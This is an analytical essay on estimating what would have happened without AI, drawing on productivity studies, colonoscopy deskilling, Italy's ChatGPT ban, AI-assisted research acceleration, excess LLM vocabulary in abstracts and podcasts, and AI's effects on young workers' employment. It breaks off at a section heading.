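Questionnaires rely on respondents to estimate how they would work without AI. METR asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI had changed their work, and the median answers were a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value they produced and a threefold gain in speed. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier 40-point error, or have overcorrected for it.

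The speed-up from AI can be larger than the gain in value because people take on new work when AI makes it fast. In METR's example, an academic spends four hours of a working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Averaged over the week, the speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. But without AI, the academic would have skipped the website and spent those four hours on something else. If the website is worth about as much as that other work, the gain in value is about zero. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* therefore separates the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value. An experiment that times the same task with and without AI doesn't show whether anyone would have attempted the task in the never-deployed world.

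*We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests estimating once how long each of a set of tasks would take a person without AI, then paying people to do the tasks with each new model. A basic JavaScript interpreter, for example, might take a programmer in 2022 about 80 hours without AI. Testing each model on 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost about $10,000. Nobody is asked to work without AI, so refusals aren't a problem. But if the interpreter would really have taken 40 hours, every speed-up calculated from the 80-hour estimate is double what it should be.

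METR has since used the fixed-task design to compare a newer AI with an older one, rather than with no AI. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. An analyst could try to estimate the speed-up over no AI by multiplying the results of a series of such comparisons, but the first comparison would still need people working without AI, and a speed-up on one task may not carry over to another.

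### Detection rates before and after AI

Even people who willingly give up AI may not work as they did before they used it. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others.

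They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma:

| Period and condition | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points) remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One possible explanation for the fall is that doctors search less actively when they expect the AI to prompt them. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI.

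The data support two opposite conclusions about the AI. Compared with days when it was off, it raised detection by about three points. Compared with the period before it arrived, detection with AI was about three points lower. The two are related by

(on − off) = (on − before) + (before − off)

which here is 3 = −3 + 6. The last term is the skill that the endoscopists appear to have lost, and a comparison of AI-on with AI-off days counts it as part of the AI's benefit. With this many patients, either three-point difference could be chance.

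If the fall in detection is real, a centre that already uses the AI should keep it on, at least until its doctors have regained their skill, because switching it off would lower detection to 22.4%. A centre that has never had the AI would do better to stay without it, at 28.4%. The baseline for deciding whether to keep the AI is therefore detection after it is switched off, while the baseline for deciding whether to adopt it is detection where it was never deployed.

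The same problem could affect randomised trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some doctors in the unaided groups had already lost skill through using AI. If every unaided doctor's detection rate had fallen by six percentage points, the gain from AI compared with never having introduced it would be two points instead of eight. Zhou thinks the suggestion is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the unaided doctors had used AI before.

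### Other reasons for the fall

The endoscopy study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may also have spent less time on each examination. The study did not record how long they took to withdraw the camera, when they do much of the searching, and Zhou notes that this could matter a great deal.

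Patients after the change were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so each one-point drop in the share of older patients would lower the detection rate by about 0.2 points. A six-point fall would require that share to drop by 29 points. It probably dropped by only a few, since the median age was close to 60 in both periods. The later group had more men, who have more adenomas, which would have raised the rate. Age and sex therefore can't account for the fall, though unrecorded differences might. Zhou adds that it is unclear from the paper whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned to that group.

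Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more typical ones. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which fits this explanation. But they also fell at the two centres with lower rates, where regression to the mean should have raised them.

The fall also differed between men and women. Among the 14 men, detection fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Among the five women, it fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the total fall. Because the result depends so much on five people, the study needs to be repeated before anyone treats six points as the size of the effect.

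van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accept the fall but argue that it needn't mean harm. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and put their attention elsewhere, for example into exposing more of the bowel wall. They recommend that hospitals schedule regular work with the AI off and audit performance with and without it separately. Such audits would show the switched-off rate, but the practice sessions would also change it.

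Skill may also rise. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, treats the study as a reassuring sign that endoscopists learn from AI. If they do, they work better unaided after adoption than they did before it, so comparing days with the AI on to days with it off understates what the AI has added.

Programmers could lose skill in the same way, although METR's experiments did not test for it. If they have, an experiment today would overstate how much time AI saves compared with a world where it was never deployed. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which could reflect lost skill or only lost patience. Either way, the second METR study probably contains both errors, and they partly cancel, but nobody can tell from its data by how much.

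### A country without ChatGPT

Neither METR nor the Polish centres could remove AI from everyone at once. Italy came close to doing so at the end of March 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April.

A ban has advantages over an experiment that people can decline. Italian programmers could not choose which tasks to do without ChatGPT, and enthusiasts lost it along with everyone else. Colleagues and local competitors lost it too, so the ban was more like a world without the AI than like one person losing access. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so people had had little time to lose skills or reorganise their work around it. Italy in April 2023 was probably much closer to a world where ChatGPT had never been deployed than it would be under a ban in late 2026.

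But people could get round the block with software that hides a user's location. If output among ChatGPT's users had fallen by 10%, and a third of them had kept access, output among those who lost it would have fallen by 15%. An analyst who did not know how many had kept access could not make that correction. Four weeks is also too short to see how people would have settled into working without ChatGPT, and the baseline applies to the 2023 version, which could do far less than current coding agents.

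### A doubling attributable to AI

Anthropic has to estimate a no-AI baseline for its own research because its safety policy sets a threshold of "dramatic acceleration", a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress that is attributable to AI. A doubling from other causes would not count, so someone has to judge how fast progress would have been without AI.

An experiment that took AI away from half the researchers is hardly possible, because it would meet stronger refusals than METR's did. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers also reflect how much people who now work with the agents would lose if they were switched off, which may be more than the agents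 have added.

Early attempts to estimate how staff would work without AI relied partly on asking them. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey gave little evidence because the sample was small, the wording had problems, and people are known to struggle with such questions. The report also relied substantially on unpublished evidence.

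In November 2026 METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main figures. The researchers measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and concluded that AI had caused most of it.

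The baseline here is the earlier rate of progress, which thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, dates from March 2024 to October 2025. Set that rate at 1, so that the current rate is 1.9. If AI caused a share q of the extra 0.9, the rate without AI would now be 1.9 − 0.9q, and AI multiplies progress by

1.9 / (1.9 − 0.9q)

The multiple is 1.31 if q is 0.5, 1.61 if q is 0.8, and 1.9 if AI caused all of the acceleration (q = 1). "The majority" could refer to any share in this range.

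The calculation also assumes that AI contributed nothing before October 2025, but Anthropic's staff were already using Claude to write code by then. If AI had made progress 20% faster in that period, the rate without AI would have been 1/1.2, or 0.83, of the actual rate. If AI also caused all of the later acceleration, it now multiplies progress by 1.9/0.83, or about 2.3, which is above the threshold.

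The estimate also depends on which models are included. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, and adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a much smaller change. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% more than the 14 a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. But Epoch's period includes most of OpenAI's, so the baseline already contains some of any acceleration.

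Staff estimates are far higher than any of these. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Even if they are right about their own output, much of it may be work that, like the academic's website, nobody would have done by hand and that adds little to the next model.

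Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed". METR's researchers saw evidence on the causes that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR says much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The published figures are consistent with AI multiplying Anthropic's progress by anywhere from about 1.3 to more than 2.

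## Scientific abstracts and the words they would have used without AI

The endoscopy study had only three months of records from before the AI was introduced, but scientific writing has a much longer record. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, holds millions of dated abstracts, and ChatGPT cannot have influenced those published before its release in November 2022. Analysts can study these earlier abstracts at any time without asking anyone to give up AI. But to build a no-AI baseline for 2024, they have to extrapolate from the earlier abstracts to how scientists would have written in 2024.

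*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many abstracts authors have run through a large language model (LLM) such as ChatGPT. Its method comes from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak and colleagues make the same comparison for how often words appear in abstracts.

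### Projecting a word from 2021 and 2022

For each word and year, they calculate p, the share of abstracts that contain the word at least once. The share they would expect without AI is

q = p₋₂ + 2 · max(p₋₂ − p₋₃, 0)

Here p₋₂ and p₋₃ are the shares two and three years earlier, which for 2024 means 2022 and 2021. The formula extends the rise between them for two more years. It skips 2023 because some authors were already using ChatGPT. If the word became rarer between 2021 and 2022, the formula keeps it at its 2022 level, which gives a smaller estimate of any later excess than continuing the decline would.

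*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives yearly shares for abstracts in the journals of MDPI, a large open-access publisher. Applying the formula to three of its words gives:

| Word | 2021 | 2022 | Projected 2024 | Observed 2024 | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| enhance | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.4% | 8.9% | 5.5 |
| crucial | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 9.9% | 6.0 |
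| pivotal | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.6 |

The excess gives a lower bound on a, the share of abstracts that went through a model. An abstract that contains "crucial" either would have contained it anyway or contains it because of a model. The first group is at most 3.9% of abstracts, and the second is at most a. Together they make up the 9.9% of abstracts that contain the word, so 9.9% is at most 3.9% + a, and a is at least 6.0%.

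Every word gives a bound of this kind, and the largest excess gives the most informative bound. Adding the excesses would count an abstract twice if it contained both "crucial" and "enhance". We can get a higher bound by grouping several words and comparing the observed and projected shares of abstracts that contain at least one of them.

The true share may be much higher than the bound, because models don't add "crucial" to every abstract they edit. If editing added the word to 30% of the abstracts, a 6-point excess would mean that authors had used a model on 20% of all abstracts. If it added the word to 10%, they would have used one on 60%. The share is again only partially identified, with a range from 6% to 100%.

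### Fifteen million abstracts

Kobak and colleagues applied the method to 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024. The rarer word "delves" appeared in 28 times as many 2024 abstracts as projected. The share of abstracts containing the common word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected, which by itself implies that at least 5.2% of abstracts were processed with a language model.

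Kobak and colleagues then built two non-overlapping groups of words. The excess was 13.6 percentage points for a group of 291 rare words and 13.4 for a group of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "within". They averaged the two to estimate that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year, were written with the help of a language model. The lower bound was about 5% for Britain and Australia and about 20% for China and South Korea. They suggest that native English speakers may use models as often as others but remove the telltale words.

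For comparison, they measured an excess of 6.9 points for four Covid words ("covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars") in 2021. That year, 190 individual words had a marked excess, compared with 454 in 2024. Almost all of the 2021 words were about subject matter, such as "respiratory", whereas 379 of the 2024 words were about style.

### Would the old trend have continued?

The Covid figure also shows how the method can go wrong. Nobody was writing abstracts with ChatGPT in 2021, yet the formula gave an excess of 6.9 points, because the world had changed in a way that could not be predicted from previous years. The excess measures every departure from the trend, whatever caused it. Attributing the 2024 excess to AI therefore assumes that, without AI, the use of style words would have followed its earlier trend.

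Analysts can test this on years before ChatGPT, when the excess should be close to zero. Kobak and colleagues found that no word had an excess above one point in any year from 2013 to 2019. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, ran similar tests, projecting one to four years ahead. The false excess was between 0.1 and 2.2 points for single words and at most 2.9 points for groups of words. Lee's single-word bound for 2024 is 3.5%, not far above these false excesses, but the bound for January to August 2026 is 16.1%.

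Lee also corrects for bias from the choice of words. An analyst who picks the words with the largest excess and then reports that excess will include some words whose excess arose by chance. Lee picked the words using half of the journals and measured their excess in the other half. The resulting bounds are 7.8% for 2024, 20.6% for 2025 and 33.0% for 2026.

These tests show that trends held in ordinary years, but 2024 might not have been ordinary even without AI. The 2024 projection is based on 2021 and 2022, which were pandemic years. If Covid papers used a style word less often than usual, its return to normal afterwards would look like an effect of AI.

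A projection from two years is also sensitive to random error in those years' shares. When a word is becoming more common, the formula simplifies to 3p₋₂ − 2p₋₃, so if each year's share has a random error of s, the projection has an error of √(3² + 2²)·s, or about 3.6s. PubMed as a whole has over a million abstracts a year, so s is about 0.02 percentage points for a word like "crucial" and the projection's error is negligible. But Kobak and colleagues also report bounds for subgroups with as few as 300 abstracts a year, where s is about 1.1 points and the projection's error is nearly four points, as large as the share being projected.

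Fitting a line through more years reduces this error. A line through the 13 years from 2010 to 2022, extended to 2024, has an error of about 0.65s, but this requires the stronger assumption that the word's use had been changing at a constant rate since 2010.

Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, use such a line to find words that appear more often than expected in 149,452 engineering abstracts. But they estimate the share of abstracts that AI influenced by comparing each year with the flat 2022 level, which gives 15.3% for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025. They note that many of their marker words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and a flat baseline counts that ordinary growth as AI influence. If the share of abstracts with a marker word would have risen by one point a year anyway, the 2025 figure should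 be 23.9%.

In the MDPI figures, the choice of baseline seems to matter less for the words that rose fastest. The increase in "enhance" by 2025 is about 8.5 points when measured from the flat 2021 level and 8.1 points when measured from a projection based on 2021 and 2022. A different straight line might change the estimates by a few points, but it could not explain most of the increase.

### Topic or style

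Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, object that excess vocabulary alone is a doubtful sign of AI use in a field such as machine learning, where popular topics change every year. Kobak and colleagues' main defence is that they counted only style words. They separated these from content words by hand, without knowing which year each word came from.

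Lee tested the objection in two ways. In the first, three language models independently labelled the marker words, and Lee kept only those that all three labelled as style. The 2026 bound fell from 33.0% to 14.7%. Removing words from a group lowers its bound even if every one of them is a sign of AI, so the drop doesn't show that changes in topic caused the other 18.3 points. In the second, Lee paired each 2026 abstract with the most similar abstract that the same journal had published before ChatGPT. The excess was then 34.1 points, about the same as without the pairing. The second test is more convincing because it keeps all the words and holds the subject roughly constant.

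Other studies hold the subject constant by having a model revise existing text. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared over 37,000 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT. Some changes were clearly topical, such as the rise of "prompt" and the decline of "embedding". Others were stylistic, with "utilize" gaining on "use" and "comprehensive" on "good". They then asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, and it made similar stylistic changes. Topic can't explain those changes, because each passage was about the same thing before and after.

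*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) also has a human baseline for each text. In 2021, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after receiving an expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three recent models. The students made small changes in various directions, while the models made larger changes that pushed the essays in the same direction, even when the instruction was to correct only the grammar.

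These experiments show what models do to a text but not how many authors use them. To estimate this, Geng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 revise old abstracts, measured how much it changed each word's frequency, and calculated what share of revised abstracts would produce the changes in recent ones. The experiment supplies the figure missing from the "crucial" example (the 30% or the 10%), so the result is an estimate instead of a bound. But the estimate depends on the model and the instruction, as they acknowledge. Lee had models write 1,437 Korean abstracts for a similar purpose. The estimated share for 2026 was 77% to 97% if authors had used models to draft their abstracts, and 66% to 90% if they had used models to rewrite them. The lower bound of 33% requires no assumption about how authors use models.

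### The last clean years recede

The projection for 2024 extends the trend two years past 2022, the last year unaffected by AI. A projection for 2026 has to extend it four years, and one for 2030 eight years. With two base years, the random error grows from 3.6s to 6.4s and then to 12s. If the slope is also off by 0.1 points a year, that adds an error of 0.2 points to the 2024 projection and 0.8 points to the 2030 projection.

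Moving the base years forward would be worse. For "enhance" in MDPI abstracts in 2025, the original formula would use 2022 and 2023 as base years, with shares of 3.2% and 4.9%. It would project 4.9 + 2 × 1.7 = 8.3%, and the observed 11.6% would exceed that by 3.3 points instead of 8.1. For 2026, the base years would be 2023 and 2024, and the formula would project 16.9%. As with the football fans, the baseline would already include AI's influence, so AI would appear to have had no effect on the word unless its share rose above 16.9%.

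Marker words also go out of date. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" became rarer in abstracts soon after researchers pointed it out as a sign of ChatGPT in early 2024, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept rising. In MDPI abstracts, "crucial" fell from 9.9% in 2024 to 7.9% in 2025, and its excess fell from 6.0 points to 3.8. The bound from that word fell although authors were almost certainly using models more. Newer models also favour different words, so analysts have to keep choosing new markers, and a fall in any one of them is weak evidence about use.

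Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed an excess of LLM vocabulary by the end of 2025. This figure covers full texts, which give authors many more places to use a model than an abstract does. Lee applied the same estimator to Korean abstracts and got 72.1% for 2026, more than twice the 33.0% bound, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. But if either figure is roughly right, analysts can no longer learn how scientists write unaided from typical recent papers.

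### AI's vocabulary in human speech

Scientists who don't use a language model may still pick up its words from papers, emails and colleagues. Kobak and colleagues say their method can't separate this effect from direct use, though they expect it to be much smaller and slower. Unscripted speech is a better place to look for it, because people can't paste a model's sentences into it.

Geng and colleagues compared over 30,000 abstracts from machine-learning conferences with 1,000 talks. Eight words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "significant" and "crucial", had become more common in the talks by 2024, but the increase was smaller than in the abstracts. However, they assumed that use of these words would have stayed constant without ChatGPT, and speakers may have used a model to prepare their slides or scripts.

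In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), since extended to April 2026, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for unscripted speech. They analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, using software to keep only those that sounded spontaneous. Their baseline for each word is a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words whose use had closely matched that word's before ChatGPT.

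Suppose that for six years the share of episodes containing "delve" has matched a weighted average of the shares for two other words, called donors, with weights of 40% and 60%. The donors appear in 2% and 1% of episodes, so this average, the synthetic control, is 1.4%. Some time after ChatGPT's release, the donors appear in 2.1% and 1.1% of episodes, so the control is 1.5%. If "delve" then appears in 2.1% of episodes, its use is 40% above the control.

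Kobak and colleagues' projection relies on a word's own past, but a synthetic control also uses what happened to other words after ChatGPT's release. If podcasts become longer and most words turn up in more episodes, the control rises too. The method rests on three assumptions. First, ChatGPT must not have affected speech before its release. Second, the control must closely match the target word over a long period before the release, or the match may be a coincidence. Third, ChatGPT must not have affected the donors. Yakura and colleagues call this the assumption most at risk, because ChatGPT may have shifted the whole language. They therefore excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to each target and used only donors that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. If ChatGPT affected the donors anyway, the comparison shows only how much more it affected "delve" than the donors.

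In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" was 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a confidence interval from 22% to 63%. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of 100 donor words as if it were the target, and none departed from its control as sharply. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common relative to their controls. The effect disappeared when the researchers reran the analysis with various earlier release dates.

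By the last six months of data, use of "delve" had fallen to 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample of podcasts from all categories. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI, and newer models also use it less.

In one experiment, 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. This shows that people can pick up a chatbot's words without noticing, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because the test came minutes after the game.

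Adoption breaks the argument for the lower bound, because models may lead even authors who don't use them to write "crucial". Suppose a word would appear in 4% of abstracts if AI had never been deployed. Scientists who write unaided have picked it up, so it appears in 6% of their abstracts, and it appears in 10% of abstracts overall. The six-point excess over the projection correctly measures AI's total effect on how often abstracts contain the word. But the data show only that at least 4% of abstracts went through a model, so "at least 6%" may be false. If unaided authors instead avoid the word and use it in 3% of their abstracts, the data imply that at least 7% went through a model, so "at least 6%" is true but weaker than it could be.

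The podcast results suggest that adoption had little effect on the estimates from rare words in 2024. If unaided authors had used "delves" 44% more often, that would explain less than 2% of its 28-fold increase. Adoption matters more for common words, because a 44% rise in "crucial" from its projected 3.9% would account for 1.7 of the 6.0 excess percentage points.

Asking people to write without AI today therefore gives a different baseline from the archive. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 45 people wrote an essay without a model and 55 could use one. The 45 provide a fair comparison for measuring the effect of having a model available while writing. But unlike the students of 2021, they had lived with chatbots and chatbot-written text, so their essays are closer to what people would write if AI were switched off than to what they would write if it had never been deployed.

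## Young workers and the search for an unaffected comparison group

Analysts of scientific abstracts had a fairly steady past to project from. Employment offers nothing similar, because in the three years before ChatGPT American employers went through a pandemic, a hiring boom and a sharp rise in interest rates. Economists who study AI and jobs therefore take their no-AI baseline mostly from other workers, whom AI has affected less. Their main method is difference-in-differences:

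effect = (change in the exposed group) − (change in the comparison group)

If employment in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 95 while employment in other jobs rises from 100 to 103, the estimated effect of AI is −5 − 3 = −8. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both would have changed by the same amount without AI. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) calls this assumption fundamentally untestable, because nobody can observe how the exposed group would have changed without AI. Evidence that the groups moved together before AI arrived makes the assumption more credible but doesn't confirm it. The comparison group must also be unaffected by AI.

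### The 19% gap

The best-known estimates come from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by an index of how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, and divided them into five groups.

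Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The same calculation on data through July 2025 gave 15%. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, and separations did not rise.

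Brynjolfsson and colleagues present this as a description of the data, not an estimate of what AI caused. One reason for caution is that employment in the most and least exposed occupations had already diverged before ChatGPT. Relative employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points early in the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. The researchers reply that the pandemic gain had disappeared by November 2022, and that a return to normal would have stopped there. This is a good argument that the later decline isn't just the pandemic gain reversing. But the 13-point rise happened without generative AI, which shows that other events can separate these groups. It is therefore far from certain that they would have followed parallel trends after 2022 without AI.

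Workers over 25 provide a second comparison. They show no similar gap between exposed and less exposed jobs, which counts against causes that would affect everyone in an occupation, such as interest rates, but not against causes that affect mainly the young. Experienced workers may not be an unaffected group either, since their employment grew faster in occupations where people use AI to assist with their work.

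Education is harder to adjust for. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees. If AI mainly replaces knowledge taught at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 is the better figure. If something else hurt graduates, such as pandemic schooling, 9 is better. The payroll records can't easily settle which is right because they lack overlap. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there are no graduate jobs with very low exposure to compare with the others.

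The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data and 2.2 points in a large census survey, and the survey estimate's confidence interval included zero. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services. In other industries, young people may have found work at firms outside the ADP sample.

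### Remote work as the other suspect

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that economists have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners at a distance, so a firm that goes remote has a reason to prefer experienced staff. Jobs that people can do from home are also largely the ones AI can help with. Across 683 occupations, rankings by remote work and by AI exposure have a correlation of 0.77, with software developers near the top of both and electricians and janitors near the bottom.

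They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In one version of the analysis, they estimated how much further the junior share of new hires fell when an occupation's exposure was one standard deviation higher:

| Exposure to | Entered alone | Entered together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 points | −1.42 points |
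| Generative AI | −1.34 points | −0.41 points |

Including both measures in one regression in effect compares jobs that are equally suited to remote work but differ in AI exposure, and most of the apparent effect of AI then disappears. Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than similar firms that had not. They had no equivalent measure of which firms adopted AI. When two causes overlap, regression estimates tend to attribute too much to the one that is measured better, and the AI index is only a prediction of what models could do. Lambert and Schindler simulated this measurement problem and concluded that the AI index would have to be implausibly noisy to explain their result.

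When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's remote-work measure to their analysis, the 18-point gap shrank only to 15 points. When they followed the other team's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a decline in the junior share of hires. They attribute the disagreement to the data, since they used payrolls while Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements. The teams also define "junior" differently, Brynjolfsson's by age and Lambert and Schindler by type of position. Young people's employment also fell most in occupations where people use the chatbot Claude to automate tasks. This pattern supports AI as the cause, since remote work does not obviously explain it.

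The timing is also in dispute. David Deming, a Harvard economist, notes in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. According to 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*, the Stanford team acknowledged in a follow-up that meaningful effects of AI might have begun as late as 2024. If so, part of the 19% gap opened before AI could have caused it. Deming's point is strong evidence that something else started the decline, but it does much less to explain why the gap widened from 15% to 19% in the past year, most of which falls after Lambert and Schindler's data end.

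Unemployment figures have not settled whether AI is making it harder for young people to find work. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a New York Fed analysis that found unemployment among young graduates rose along with remote jobs, and that AI did not explain the rise. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* infers that AI is probably not the cause, since unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, even though graduates are much more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

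### When displaced workers join the comparison group

That inference assumes that AI's effect on graduates doesn't spread to people without degrees. But a graduate who can't get an office job may take a shop job that would otherwise have gone to someone without a degree, and unemployment then rises in both groups. This spillover onto the comparison group is a problem for every study described above.

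Suppose there are 100 exposed jobs and 100 less exposed ones, and that neither number would have changed without AI. AI eliminates 10 exposed jobs, and 4 of the people who lost them find less exposed work. There are now 90 exposed jobs and 104 less exposed ones, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of −10 − 4 = −14. The true effect is −10 on exposed jobs and −6 on total employment.

More data of this kind would not correct the error. If each group would have had L jobs without AI, the effects are 90 − L and 104 − L, and their difference is −14 whatever L is. If L is 104, AI destroyed 14 jobs in the first group and had no effect on the second. If L is 97, it destroyed seven in the first and created seven in the second. The records and the parallel trends assumption together determine only the difference between the two effects. To get either effect, an analyst has to assume a value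 for the other, usually zero for the comparison group.

We can apply this to the payroll figures. In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 were in the more exposed jobs. The table uses the reported growth rates, rounds to whole jobs, and assumes that AI caused the whole gap.

| Young workers in | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 without AI, if nobody displaced found a less exposed job | June 2026 without AI, if everybody displaced did |
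|---|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed jobs | 57 | 51 | 63 | 56 |
| Less exposed jobs | 43 | 47 | 47 | 42 |
| All jobs | 100 | 98 | 110 | 98 |

On the first assumption, this age group has lost 12 jobs per 100 to AI. On the second, it has lost none overall, and AI has lowered employment in the more exposed jobs by 9%, not 19%. The loss could exceed 12 per 100 if AI also reduced hiring in the less exposed jobs.

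Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for young workers switching between more and less exposed occupations and found no meaningful change in the rate. That makes the second assumption less likely but doesn't exclude it. Because the gap arose through hiring, the displaced are mostly people who never got an exposed job. A graduate who goes straight into a less exposed job appears in the records as a new hire, not as someone who switched. The researchers also note that total employment of young workers stayed roughly flat while employment in every older group grew, and they conclude that moves into less exposed jobs did not fully make up for the decline. That conclusion implicitly uses older workers as the baseline for young ones.

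### A subsidy for one student and for a whole country

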